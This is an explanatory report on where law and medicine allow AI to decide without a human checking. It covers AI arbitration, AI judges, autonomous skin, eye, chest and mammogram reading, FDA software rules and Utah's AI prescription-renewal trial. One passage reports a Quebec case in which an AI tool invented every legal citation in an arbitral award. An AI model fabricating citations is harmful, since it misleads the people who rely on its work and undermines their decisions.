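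Britain has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions came into force in February 2026, organisations can generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell the person affected, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so having someone approve the machine's decision without reviewing it should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

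The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. Its draft would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of permitted cases. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The original Article 22 applies until the EU's legislators adopt a replacement.

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used in similar ways in arbitration. AI used for administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not in this class. The Act also bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits, though AI may support a human assessment based on facts about actual criminal activity.

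The preamble to the EU AI Act states that the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create a duty by itself. The binding text doesn't ban AI judges outright, and Article 14, on human oversight, doesn't require a person to decide every case. National law sets firmer limits, such as France's ban on automated court decisions.

### An AI that drafts the award

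German courts already automate payment orders for undisputed debts. A program processes the creditor's application, and if the debtor objects, the order stops and the dispute can go before a judge. This works because there is usually no dispute to decide until the debtor objects.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, uses AI for contested disputes. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the system's launch on 3 November 2025. The system takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can resolve from documents alone. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past decisions.

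Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties must agree to use the AI system. They submit their arguments and evidence, then correct or comment on the AI's summaries. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and the award takes effect only once the arbitrator signs it.

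Parties see the summaries but not the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. So they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or approved it after a brief look. The rules require diligence and good faith but do not require the arbitrator to explain any changes. The AI also selects the arbitrator who will review its work, though a party can object to that person for bias, lack of diligence or another legal reason.

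The human arbitrator's signature doesn't let the losing party sue anyone, because both parties agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator can be held liable. The signature may matter legally mainly because it makes the award enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that an award from "pure AI", with no human signing off, might not be enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925.

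Consent removes much of the concern about legitimacy when two builders disagree over an invoice. If the respondent refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration where the contract provides for it, and the claimant gets back the $2,500 filing cost. Consent would mean less in consumer and employment disputes, which the AAA hopes to expand into, because the company usually writes the contract and the other side can only accept or reject it.

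Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, and its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes these figures to "early testing". The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right.

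In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to AI without the parties' agreement, so they had not received the procedure they agreed to. The legal errors alone would not have been enough. As Gowling WLG explains, the court held that an arbitrator's mistake of law is no basis for annulment, even on a matter of public policy.

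The ruling comes close to separating legitimacy from the other reasons for requiring a human judge. Parties to an arbitration accept the risk that their arbitrator will get the law wrong, but they chose that arbitrator to decide. The invented citations mattered mainly as evidence that someone or something else had decided the case. An arbitrator who copied an AI award with no errors would have committed the same wrong, but probably would not have been caught.

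California has gone further than the Quebec court, which left arbitrators free to use AI as an aid. A law signed on 30 September 2026 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Reed Smith (2026) read an earlier draft as barring the AAA's system from arbitrations based in California. The AAA, which opposed the bill, can reply that its human arbitrator always makes the decision. But its rules have the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which will be hard to reconcile with that reply. The law may face a challenge under the Federal Arbitration Act, since states cannot interfere with the fundamental features of arbitration.

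California now has a binding ban for arbitrators but only advice on AI for judges. Parties often choose their arbitrators but not their judges, so if legitimacy were the only consideration, the stricter rule should probably apply to judges. Concern about legislators interfering with the courts may explain why it does not.

### Experiments on AI judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case concerned international war crimes and came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had shown the same pattern as GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried but failed to prompt the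 model into deciding more like a judge.

The experiment tested what influences a decision and did not measure accuracy or public acceptance. Each of the four versions had fewer than eight judges on average, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. GPT-4o is now an old model, though in an April 2026 lecture Posner reported the same pattern in further experiments.

One of those experiments is closer to a test of accuracy, because the rules gave a right answer. The AI models and human judges had to decide which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and made some factual and legal errors.

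Sentencing is harder to score because no one knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark and found that every language model came closer to it than the judges did. The paper suggests that well-prompted models could sentence more accurately than judges. But the result is weak evidence of accuracy, though good evidence of consistency. A program that gave everyone the average sentence for their offence would also score very well, and if the judges were all too harsh, the closest model would be too harsh as well.

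*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which members of the public read about legal proceedings and rated how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI made the decision, whether the affected person got a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. People rated the human proceedings as fairer, but giving the affected person a hearing with the AI and making its decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. In some comparisons, people saw the AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one.

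The gap came mostly from beliefs that a human would reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly, and much less from doubts about whether the person had a chance to speak. Some of the demand for a human judge may therefore be a demand for a competent one, and that part could fade as people come to trust AI's accuracy. However, participants were rating a story about someone else's bail hearing, and they might respond differently after losing their own.

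### Is there a right to a human decision?

The best-known sceptic is Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he found that the usual justifications for such a right do not support a general one. He proposed "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it rates as 30% likely to reoffend do so.

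Huq's proposal fits predictions better than judgments. Researchers can compare a forecast of reoffending with what happened later, at least for people who were released, but no later event can settle whether a driver was negligent or whether four years was the just sentence. The case for a human judge on such questions has to be assessed on other arguments.

A judge gives reasons, and people can hold the judge to them on appeal or in the next similar case. Posner objects that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but he concedes that human judges' opinions also often leave out what really moved them. An AI is easier to examine in one respect, because researchers can change a single fact and run the same case again, which no litigant can do with a judge. Posner and Saran used this method to show that sympathy made no difference to GPT-4o's decisions.

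An AI judge is not a continuing person who must live with what they wrote. A vendor can replace the model before the next case, and the new model has no reason to be embarrassed by the old one's opinion. Posner told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," referring to cases that could go either way.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron showed how automated government systems can undermine a person's right to notice and a hearing. People often received no usable explanation of why a computer had cut off their benefits, and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. She proposed that systems record the rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

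A hearing is of little use to people who can't afford one or have to wait two years for it. An AI could read every page a tenant submits, at any hour and for very little money, while a judge with 40 cases that morning may give the tenant five minutes. This is the best reply to Citron's concern, and her own remedies do not strictly require a human judge. The reply is strongest for small claims, where the realistic alternative may be no decision at all, and weaker when someone faces prison, because the state can be expected to pay for a proper hearing before imprisoning anyone.

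Citron also found that programmers can change the law by accident when they turn it into code. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. No legislature had voted for those rules, and the public had no chance to comment on them. A company that trains an AI judge raises a similar worry about democratic authority, because voters did not choose the company and it may keep its methods secret.

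A legislature could meet part of this objection by openly authorising an AI court and publishing the tests it must pass. That would arguably give the system as good a mandate as an unelected judge with life tenure. But this mandate would not protect the court's independence. A government that wants different rulings from human judges has to replace or intimidate them one by one, but it could retrain an AI judge overnight and change rulings in every courtroom. Publishing each update and giving control of the system to an independent body would help, though a government determined to control the courts might ignore both safeguards.

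Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), distinguish "equitable justice", which allows discretion and mercy, from "codified justice", which favours standard rules. They expect AI to push courts towards codified justice because rules are easier to automate. A person who stole medicine for a sick child might then get the usual sentence for theft.

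But discretion also lets in irrelevant considerations. The judges in the war crimes experiment responded to how likeable the defendant seemed, which is a poor measure of who deserves mercy. Outcomes can also depend on which judge happens to be assigned. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil suits in US federal trial courts, which assign cases to judges at random, and found that judges' biographies help predict the outcomes. A related argument on Verfassungsblog is that unquestioned trust in humans can entrench bad practices simply because they are human.

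One compromise would let a human judge reduce a sentence that an AI proposed but never increase it. This would preserve mercy but also some of the favouritism. It would not suit civil cases, where leniency towards one side harms the other.

Courts develop the law partly by departing from old rules when a new case shows that they no longer make sense. An AI trained on past opinions might keep repeating them, and later models would then learn from its repetitions. Re and Solow-Niederman warn that automation can thus change a legal system's values as well as its speed. They also fear that people will feel alienated from the law as fewer take part in it.

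AI could help judges interpret the law without deciding cases for them. One federal appeals judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and found the answer helpful. Some judges and scholars hope this use of AI will make interpretation more objective, but Pruss and Allen reject this claim in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. A model's answer about ordinary usage also cannot settle whether a court should follow ordinary usage.

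The concern about doctrine is much weaker in routine disputes. Private arbitration awards are usually confidential and do not bind later courts, so an AI that decides a $20,000 dispute over drywall does little to keep the law from changing. Courts could also automate simple first decisions and keep humans for appeals. Appeals judges, though, depend on someone below them noticing that a case is unusual. A losing party could do that by appealing, but people with small claims and no lawyer rarely know which old rule to ask a court to change.

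## Which diagnoses can AI make without a clinician checking?

A diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong, whereas nobody can look up the correct prison sentence. A biopsy can show that a mole was cancer, and a tumour that a radiologist missed will often grow until someone notices it. Most of the argument over who must check a scan is therefore about errors, which fall under the capability ground for requiring sign-off.

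Regulators have authorised AI to act alone on some images of skin, eyes and chests, mostly to send healthy patients home. AI has also taken over part of the reading of mammograms, but a radiologist generally still looks at every image.

| Image | Is autonomous use authorised? | What takes effect unchecked | What clinicians still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion | Yes, in the UK and EU | A benign result, which ends the urgent referral | Every lesion that the AI marks as cancer or pre-cancer |
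| Retina of a person with diabetes | Yes, in the US | An instruction to return in a year or to see an eye specialist | The eyes of people whom the AI refers |
| Chest X-ray | Yes, in the EU, for at least one product | A report that the X-ray is normal | All other X-rays |
| Mammogram | Generally not | Nothing | Every mammogram, once or twice |

Authorisation permits autonomous use without requiring it. A hospital can still insist that a clinician review each result.

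### Why AI rules disease out first

Suppose family doctors refer 1,000 people with suspicious moles, and 60 of them have skin cancer. An AI flags 700 for a dermatologist and clears the other 300.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 57 | 643 | 700 |
| AI clears | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease that the test flags, here 57 of 60, or 95%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who don't have the disease, here 297 of 300, or 99%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease that the test clears, here 297 of 940, or 32%.

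A patient who has just been cleared cares most about the negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease. But when a disease is rare, this value can be high even for a poor test. If 60 of 1,000 people had the disease, a program that cleared everyone without examining them would have a negative predictive value of 94% and a sensitivity of zero. If only 10 had it, the negative predictive value would rise to 99%.

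The example also shows why hospitals automate the negative result first. Clearing 300 people saves 300 reviews. Automating the positive result would save much less work, because a clinician would still have to perform the biopsy and plan the treatment. It would also wrongly diagnose 643 healthy people among the 700 flagged. Automating the negative result is safer because designers can set the AI to flag anything even slightly suspicious, which keeps missed cancers rare and leaves dermatologists to sort out the false alarms.

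However, nobody is looking for the mistakes that remain. A dermatologist will soon discover that a flagged mole is harmless, but the three people with cancer whom the AI missed have gone home reassured. Ruling disease out is easier to automate than confirming it because it saves more work and the AI can be very cautious, even though a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### DERM and the second read

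The most developed example is DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics. A family doctor refers a patient to the National Health Service (NHS) urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, and staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The software assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, from melanoma to benign, using the most serious one if the lesion has features of several. A benign result can end the urgent referral, and the patient receives advice to keep watching the lesion. If DERM flags possible cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

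DERM has a Class III CE mark, a European certification for the highest-risk class of medical devices. The mark covers use with or without a clinician's review. Skin Analytics says no other AI has this class of certification for autonomous use.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to adopt, first proposed more research on DERM, but in May 2025 it instead recommended the software conditionally for three years. Under NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the NHS may use DERM only once it has the necessary approvals and while the planned evidence is being gathered. NICE wants that evidence to include data from autonomous use.

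In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a *second read*, in which a clinician reviews cases the AI has already assessed. A site can drop the second read once it has "local confidence in implementation practices". NHS England does not give an error rate or a number of cases that a site must reach first, so hospitals with the same software and similar patients could drop it at very different times.

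The best evidence on what the second read achieves is *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the government commissioned from NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group. It covered four NHS sites where consultant dermatologists reviewed the cases that DERM classified as low-risk. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was above 90% at all the hospital sites.

The second readers overturned 36% of DERM's potential discharges, or 754 cases. Seven of these were cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. The hospitals' own dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754 patients.

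These figures imply about 2,100 potential discharges, so the second readers examined roughly 300 cases for each cancer they found. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, so each cancer found would cost about £5,000, plus the cost of following up the hundreds of people who didn't have cancer. If the seven cancers were DERM's only misses, about 99.7% of its benign results were correct. The evaluators found no wrongly discharged patients among those who returned within six months, though a slow-growing cancer may take longer to reappear.

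The evaluation was less conclusive about whether DERM is worth the money. Its cost-utility analysis, which compares costs with effects on health, favoured DERM at two sites and went against it at the other two. Removing the second read slightly lowered costs and slightly improved health at every site, perhaps because it would spare healthy people further appointments.

In hospitals, DERM returned an estimated £1.70 for every £1 spent, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. Ordinary teledermatology, in which dermatologists judge photographs without AI, returned an estimated £2.50, but that figure relied on data from unusually good services. The evaluators also lacked detailed records of how the four sites had performed before, and they couldn't separate DERM's effect from that of switching to photographs.

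Patients seemed fairly comfortable with the service. In the evaluation's survey, 85% rated it good or very good, and 13% were uncomfortable with AI helping to determine their diagnosis. But the second read reassured both patients and staff, and some staff did not want to lose it. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how patients would feel about a discharge that no clinician had checked. NHS England recommends asking patients for informed consent before DERM analyses their images.

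For patients with black or brown skin, NHS England recommends keeping the second read for the full three years. DERM has performed similarly in these patients so far, but they have had too few skin cancers to show whether it catches them. A high negative predictive value would be weak evidence, because even a poor test has one when almost nobody has the disease. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that the extra reviews affect 2–4% of patients, so the precaution adds little work.

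*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England are to start using DERM from autumn 2026. The three-year rollout covers another 9 million people, and 25 trusts in England already use the software. The rollout is due to continue past 2028, when NICE's evidence period ends.

Skin Analytics expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, though it also gives 40% in the same announcement. NHS England expected about 30%. In the company's monitoring data, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The company can count a missed cancer only if someone later diagnoses it and the company finds out.

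An independent comparison that the consultancy Edge Health wrote for NHS England in 2024 is more useful. Stanciuc reports that when dermatologists who saw patients in person ruled out melanoma, they were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM. For every 1,000 people cleared, the dermatologists would miss 11 melanomas and DERM would miss 2. Edge Health drew on a review of earlier studies, so the dermatologists and DERM probably did not assess the same patients. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that a dermatologist must check every benign result.

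### Eyes and chests

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an AI system called IDx-DR to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician checking the result. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the retina, and the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

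*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the trial of 900 people with diabetes that tested an autonomous system of this kind. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, with no specialist reviewing its results at the clinic. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them, and about 1.6% of the people it cleared would have the disease.

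That is a worse record than DERM's, but the consequences of a missed case differ. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, and anyone the AI misses should be tested again a year later. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, partly because they involve a separate trip to a specialist. Without an unchecked AI result, these people may get no result.

IDx-DR also has a narrow task. It looks for diabetic retinopathy and does not rule out glaucoma or a tumour. A chest X-ray is harder to clear as normal because it may show pneumonia, lung cancer, an enlarged heart or a broken rib, and a normal report implies that none of these is visible.

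The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which issues a final report only for X-rays it rates as very likely to be normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. This could save a lot of reading time at a hospital with many healthy patients, but would save little at one that X-rays mainly very sick people.

England's NHS is more cautious: radiologists will still read chest X-rays, with AI as a secondary check. Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* (2026) reports that every NHS trust in England is to have the technology by 2029. The AI may help catch a tumour that a tired radiologist overlooks.

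### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening normally involves more human checking than other scans, because many programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. The question for AI has been whether it can replace one of them.

The largest test is Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, and excluded 19 from the analysis (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

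| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's radiologists also had 44.2% less reading to do, according to Sánchez. The researchers paid particular attention to *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that screening had caught dangerous cancers in time than a rise in cancers found at screening, because many of those extra cancers might be harmless.

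The trial did not establish that AI-supported reading lowers the interval cancer rate. Its designers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it raised that rate by less than 20%. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI narrowly passed. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

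At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show what would happen if AI cleared women on its own. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a separate study of past mammograms, gives a rough idea. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so radiologists reading only the top-scoring mammograms would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. With a newer version, they would have missed about one in fifteen.

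A screening programme could lower that figure by leaving only the very lowest scores unread. The human readers also missed cancers that the software rated as high-risk. Both versions of the software gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, using images in which the original screening had not detected the disease. Radiologists and AI each find cancers that the other misses, which is a good capability argument for using both, at least until newer software removes most of the radiologist's advantage.

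### Software that escapes device review in the US

American law treats a clinician's ability to check software as a reason to regulate it less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device, and so doesn't need the FDA's authorisation, if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines;
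- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient;
- it is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads a patient's chart and lists suitable asthma drugs, along with the guidelines it followed, can meet all four criteria. DERM, IDx-DR and Transpara cannot meet all four because they analyse images.

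The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the later version. The main change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation.

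Small differences in what a program does can determine whether the FDA regulates it. An unregulated program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to review and finalise. If the program produces the findings from the scan itself, the FDA will regulate it. An unregulated program may also estimate a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking and blood tests, but not the risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent advice, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

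In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says that the change makes many uses of language models in radiology possible. He also warns that a clinician might fail to catch a wrong recommendation. That seems more likely with a single recommendation than with a list, since a list shows the clinician alternatives.

The fourth condition depends on what the software is designed to allow, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the review. A physician might have the guidelines one click away and never open them. The exemption therefore relies on the capability ground without testing whether the physician catches errors.

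### When the reader cannot tell

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from *510(k) review*, in which a manufacturer must show before sale that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The exemption would have applied to companies that already had at least one clearance for a similar device. It would have required them to monitor their products after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their users.

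The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, for reasons Carey summarises in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A company that has built one good device may not build the next one well, because finding a lesion is a different task from judging whether it is cancerous and needs different tests. Over several years, the FDA had put every application for one type of device on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had an authorised product. The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's plan for monitoring its devices.

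Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that nobody may know the true state of a patient's disease until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell for certain whether the AI has found a cancer or raised a false alarm.

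MASAI's results show how common this uncertainty is. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, screening found about 6 cancers and produced about 15 false alarms. Radiologists had looked at the mammograms of all 21 women and recalled them for further tests because they couldn't tell from the images alone which 6 had cancer. A missed cancer is even harder to recognise, because the radiologist may learn of it only when the woman returns with a lump, if at all.

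This weakens the argument that radiologists should have to approve AI results because they catch the AI's errors. A lawyer can look up whether a cited decision exists, and a physician checking an AI's prescription renewal can look up the patient's kidney tests. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a faint shadow has no answer to look up, only a second opinion, and may replace a correct result with a wrong one. In the DERM evaluation, more than 700 of the 754 discharges that dermatologists overturned did not involve cancer, which suggests that this happens often.

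A radiologist can still be useful, because they can notice that the AI has marked a scar or analysed a blurred image, and may know that the patient had surgery last year. Two imperfect opinions can also be better than one if they tend to miss different cancers, as the mammogram data suggest. A hospital can test for this benefit only by comparing the results of the AI alone with those of the AI and a radiologist together, across thousands of patients.

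By the FDA's argument, a human reader may still be necessary but is a poor substitute for testing the software before sale, because an unreliable device could mislead thousands of readers before anyone noticed the pattern of errors.

### What radiologists' societies want

In 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal scans. They said software as safe as a physician was "a long way off" (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They worried that AI would perform worse on other hospitals' scanners and patients, and that it would miss diseases it wasn't built to detect.

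The societies have since become less absolute, treating autonomous use as a question that evidence could settle. AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI* describes a later joint statement in which several radiology societies offered ways to assess whether a tool might be suitable for autonomous use.

The two American societies responded differently to Harrison.ai's petition. RSNA (2026) opposed it outright, partly because AI's failures in radiology may go unnoticed, as when a report omits a finding. It also wanted both users and manufacturers to report performance problems directly to the FDA. Demanding better tests of the software does little to protect radiologists' jobs, although radiologists do have an interest in keeping them.

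ACR (2026) listed conditions under which the FDA might grant the exemption, rather than rejecting it completely. Its members feared that hospitals would become responsible for the unpaid work of checking whether devices work, and were unsure how an exemption might affect their liability. The ACR also wanted every main user to be able to interpret the images without the AI.

That requirement is now part of the ACR's practice parameter for imaging AI, approved in May 2026. A "qualified end-user" must be a licensed practitioner who can read the images unaided and assess whether the AI's output is valid. The ACR offers the parameter as guidance and does not claim that it sets a legal standard. The ACR also tells practices to consider whether AI results should go directly into a patient's record or only after a qualified person reviews them, so the parameter does not require prior review of every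 output.

The ACR argued that if all users must be able to read scans unaided, the FDA could stop requiring evidence that a device improves its readers' performance and test the software by itself. That would make approval cheaper, but it could also make the ACR's own position harder to defend. Without studies of radiologists using the device, a regulator might know exactly how accurate the AI was but not whether the radiologist's review made its results better or worse.

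## Which treatment and insurance decisions still need a clinician?

In most of the United States, a licensed clinician still has to approve every prescription. Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions and issue first-time prescriptions for acne before a physician reviews the case. Some states require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to cover treatment, and Illinois has banned AI therapy.

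| Task | What AI may do alone | What a clinician must do | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Nothing in most states; some renewals in the later phases of Utah's trials | Approve each renewal | Capability |
| Writing a first prescription | Nothing in most states; acne creams in the later stages of one Utah trial | Choose or approve the drug | Capability |
| Psychotherapy | Nothing in Illinois | Conduct the therapy and approve any AI-drafted treatment plan | Capability |
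| Insurance cover | Usually, approve a request | Decide any denial on medical grounds, in states such as California and Washington | Capability, because wrong denials benefit the insurer |
| Clinical notes | Write a draft | Sign the note | Capability and liability |

### How Utah's renewal trial works

Checking a prescription renewal is usually easier than checking a scan, because the patient or their records can supply most of the relevant facts. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose renewals for its first medical trial partly because the task is narrow. The office can suspend a rule only if the agency that enforces it agrees. Its regulatory sandbox is separate from the one Utah's Supreme Court runs for legal services.

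The trial, with the AI company Doctronic, began in January 2026. A patient proves their identity online and photographs their pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national prescription record and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

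The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) also includes pain management drugs among the exclusions, but the official list contains ibuprofen and several other painkillers.

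The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring is also incomplete. The list included chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which the same memorandum proposes a recent blood test, and three drugs that prevent blood clots, for which it proposes current laboratory values. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The three phases appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

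1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Only the first phase has prior review. The other two are autonomous use, with retrospective review of every case and then of a sample.

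The signed agreement set the first threshold at 250 patients. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports the same figure, but Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The office later changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

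The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, most of the 250 patients could have been taking blood pressure pills, and the AI would still have been allowed to renew antidepressants on its own. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the new groups match them, physicians must review more than 2,000 prescriptions before the whole list can advance. Reviewing 250 cases in a group could still miss a rare, serious error.

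Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that seven months after the trial began, it was still in phase one and a physician was approving every renewal. The initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from its pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare and Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) both report that at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

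For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, the first physician objects, and the second agrees with the AI | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, and both physicians object | 22 |
| AI passes the case to a physician, who agrees that this was necessary | 193 |
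| AI passes the case to a physician, who finds this overly cautious | 87 |

The second physicians therefore rejected about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections. If the second physicians were right, most of the objections delayed a renewal needlessly. But a third physician might have agreed with the first, and unnecessarily asking for a blood test does fairly little harm.

The 97% figure overstates how often a physician agrees with the AI, and the 91% figure is a fairer measure. The second physicians saw only cases in which the first had objected, so their review could only raise the agreement rate. If they had reviewed every recommendation and also objected to 9%, they would have shared the first physicians' objections in 3% of cases and raised new ones in another 6%. Both physicians would then have agreed with only 85% of the recommendations.

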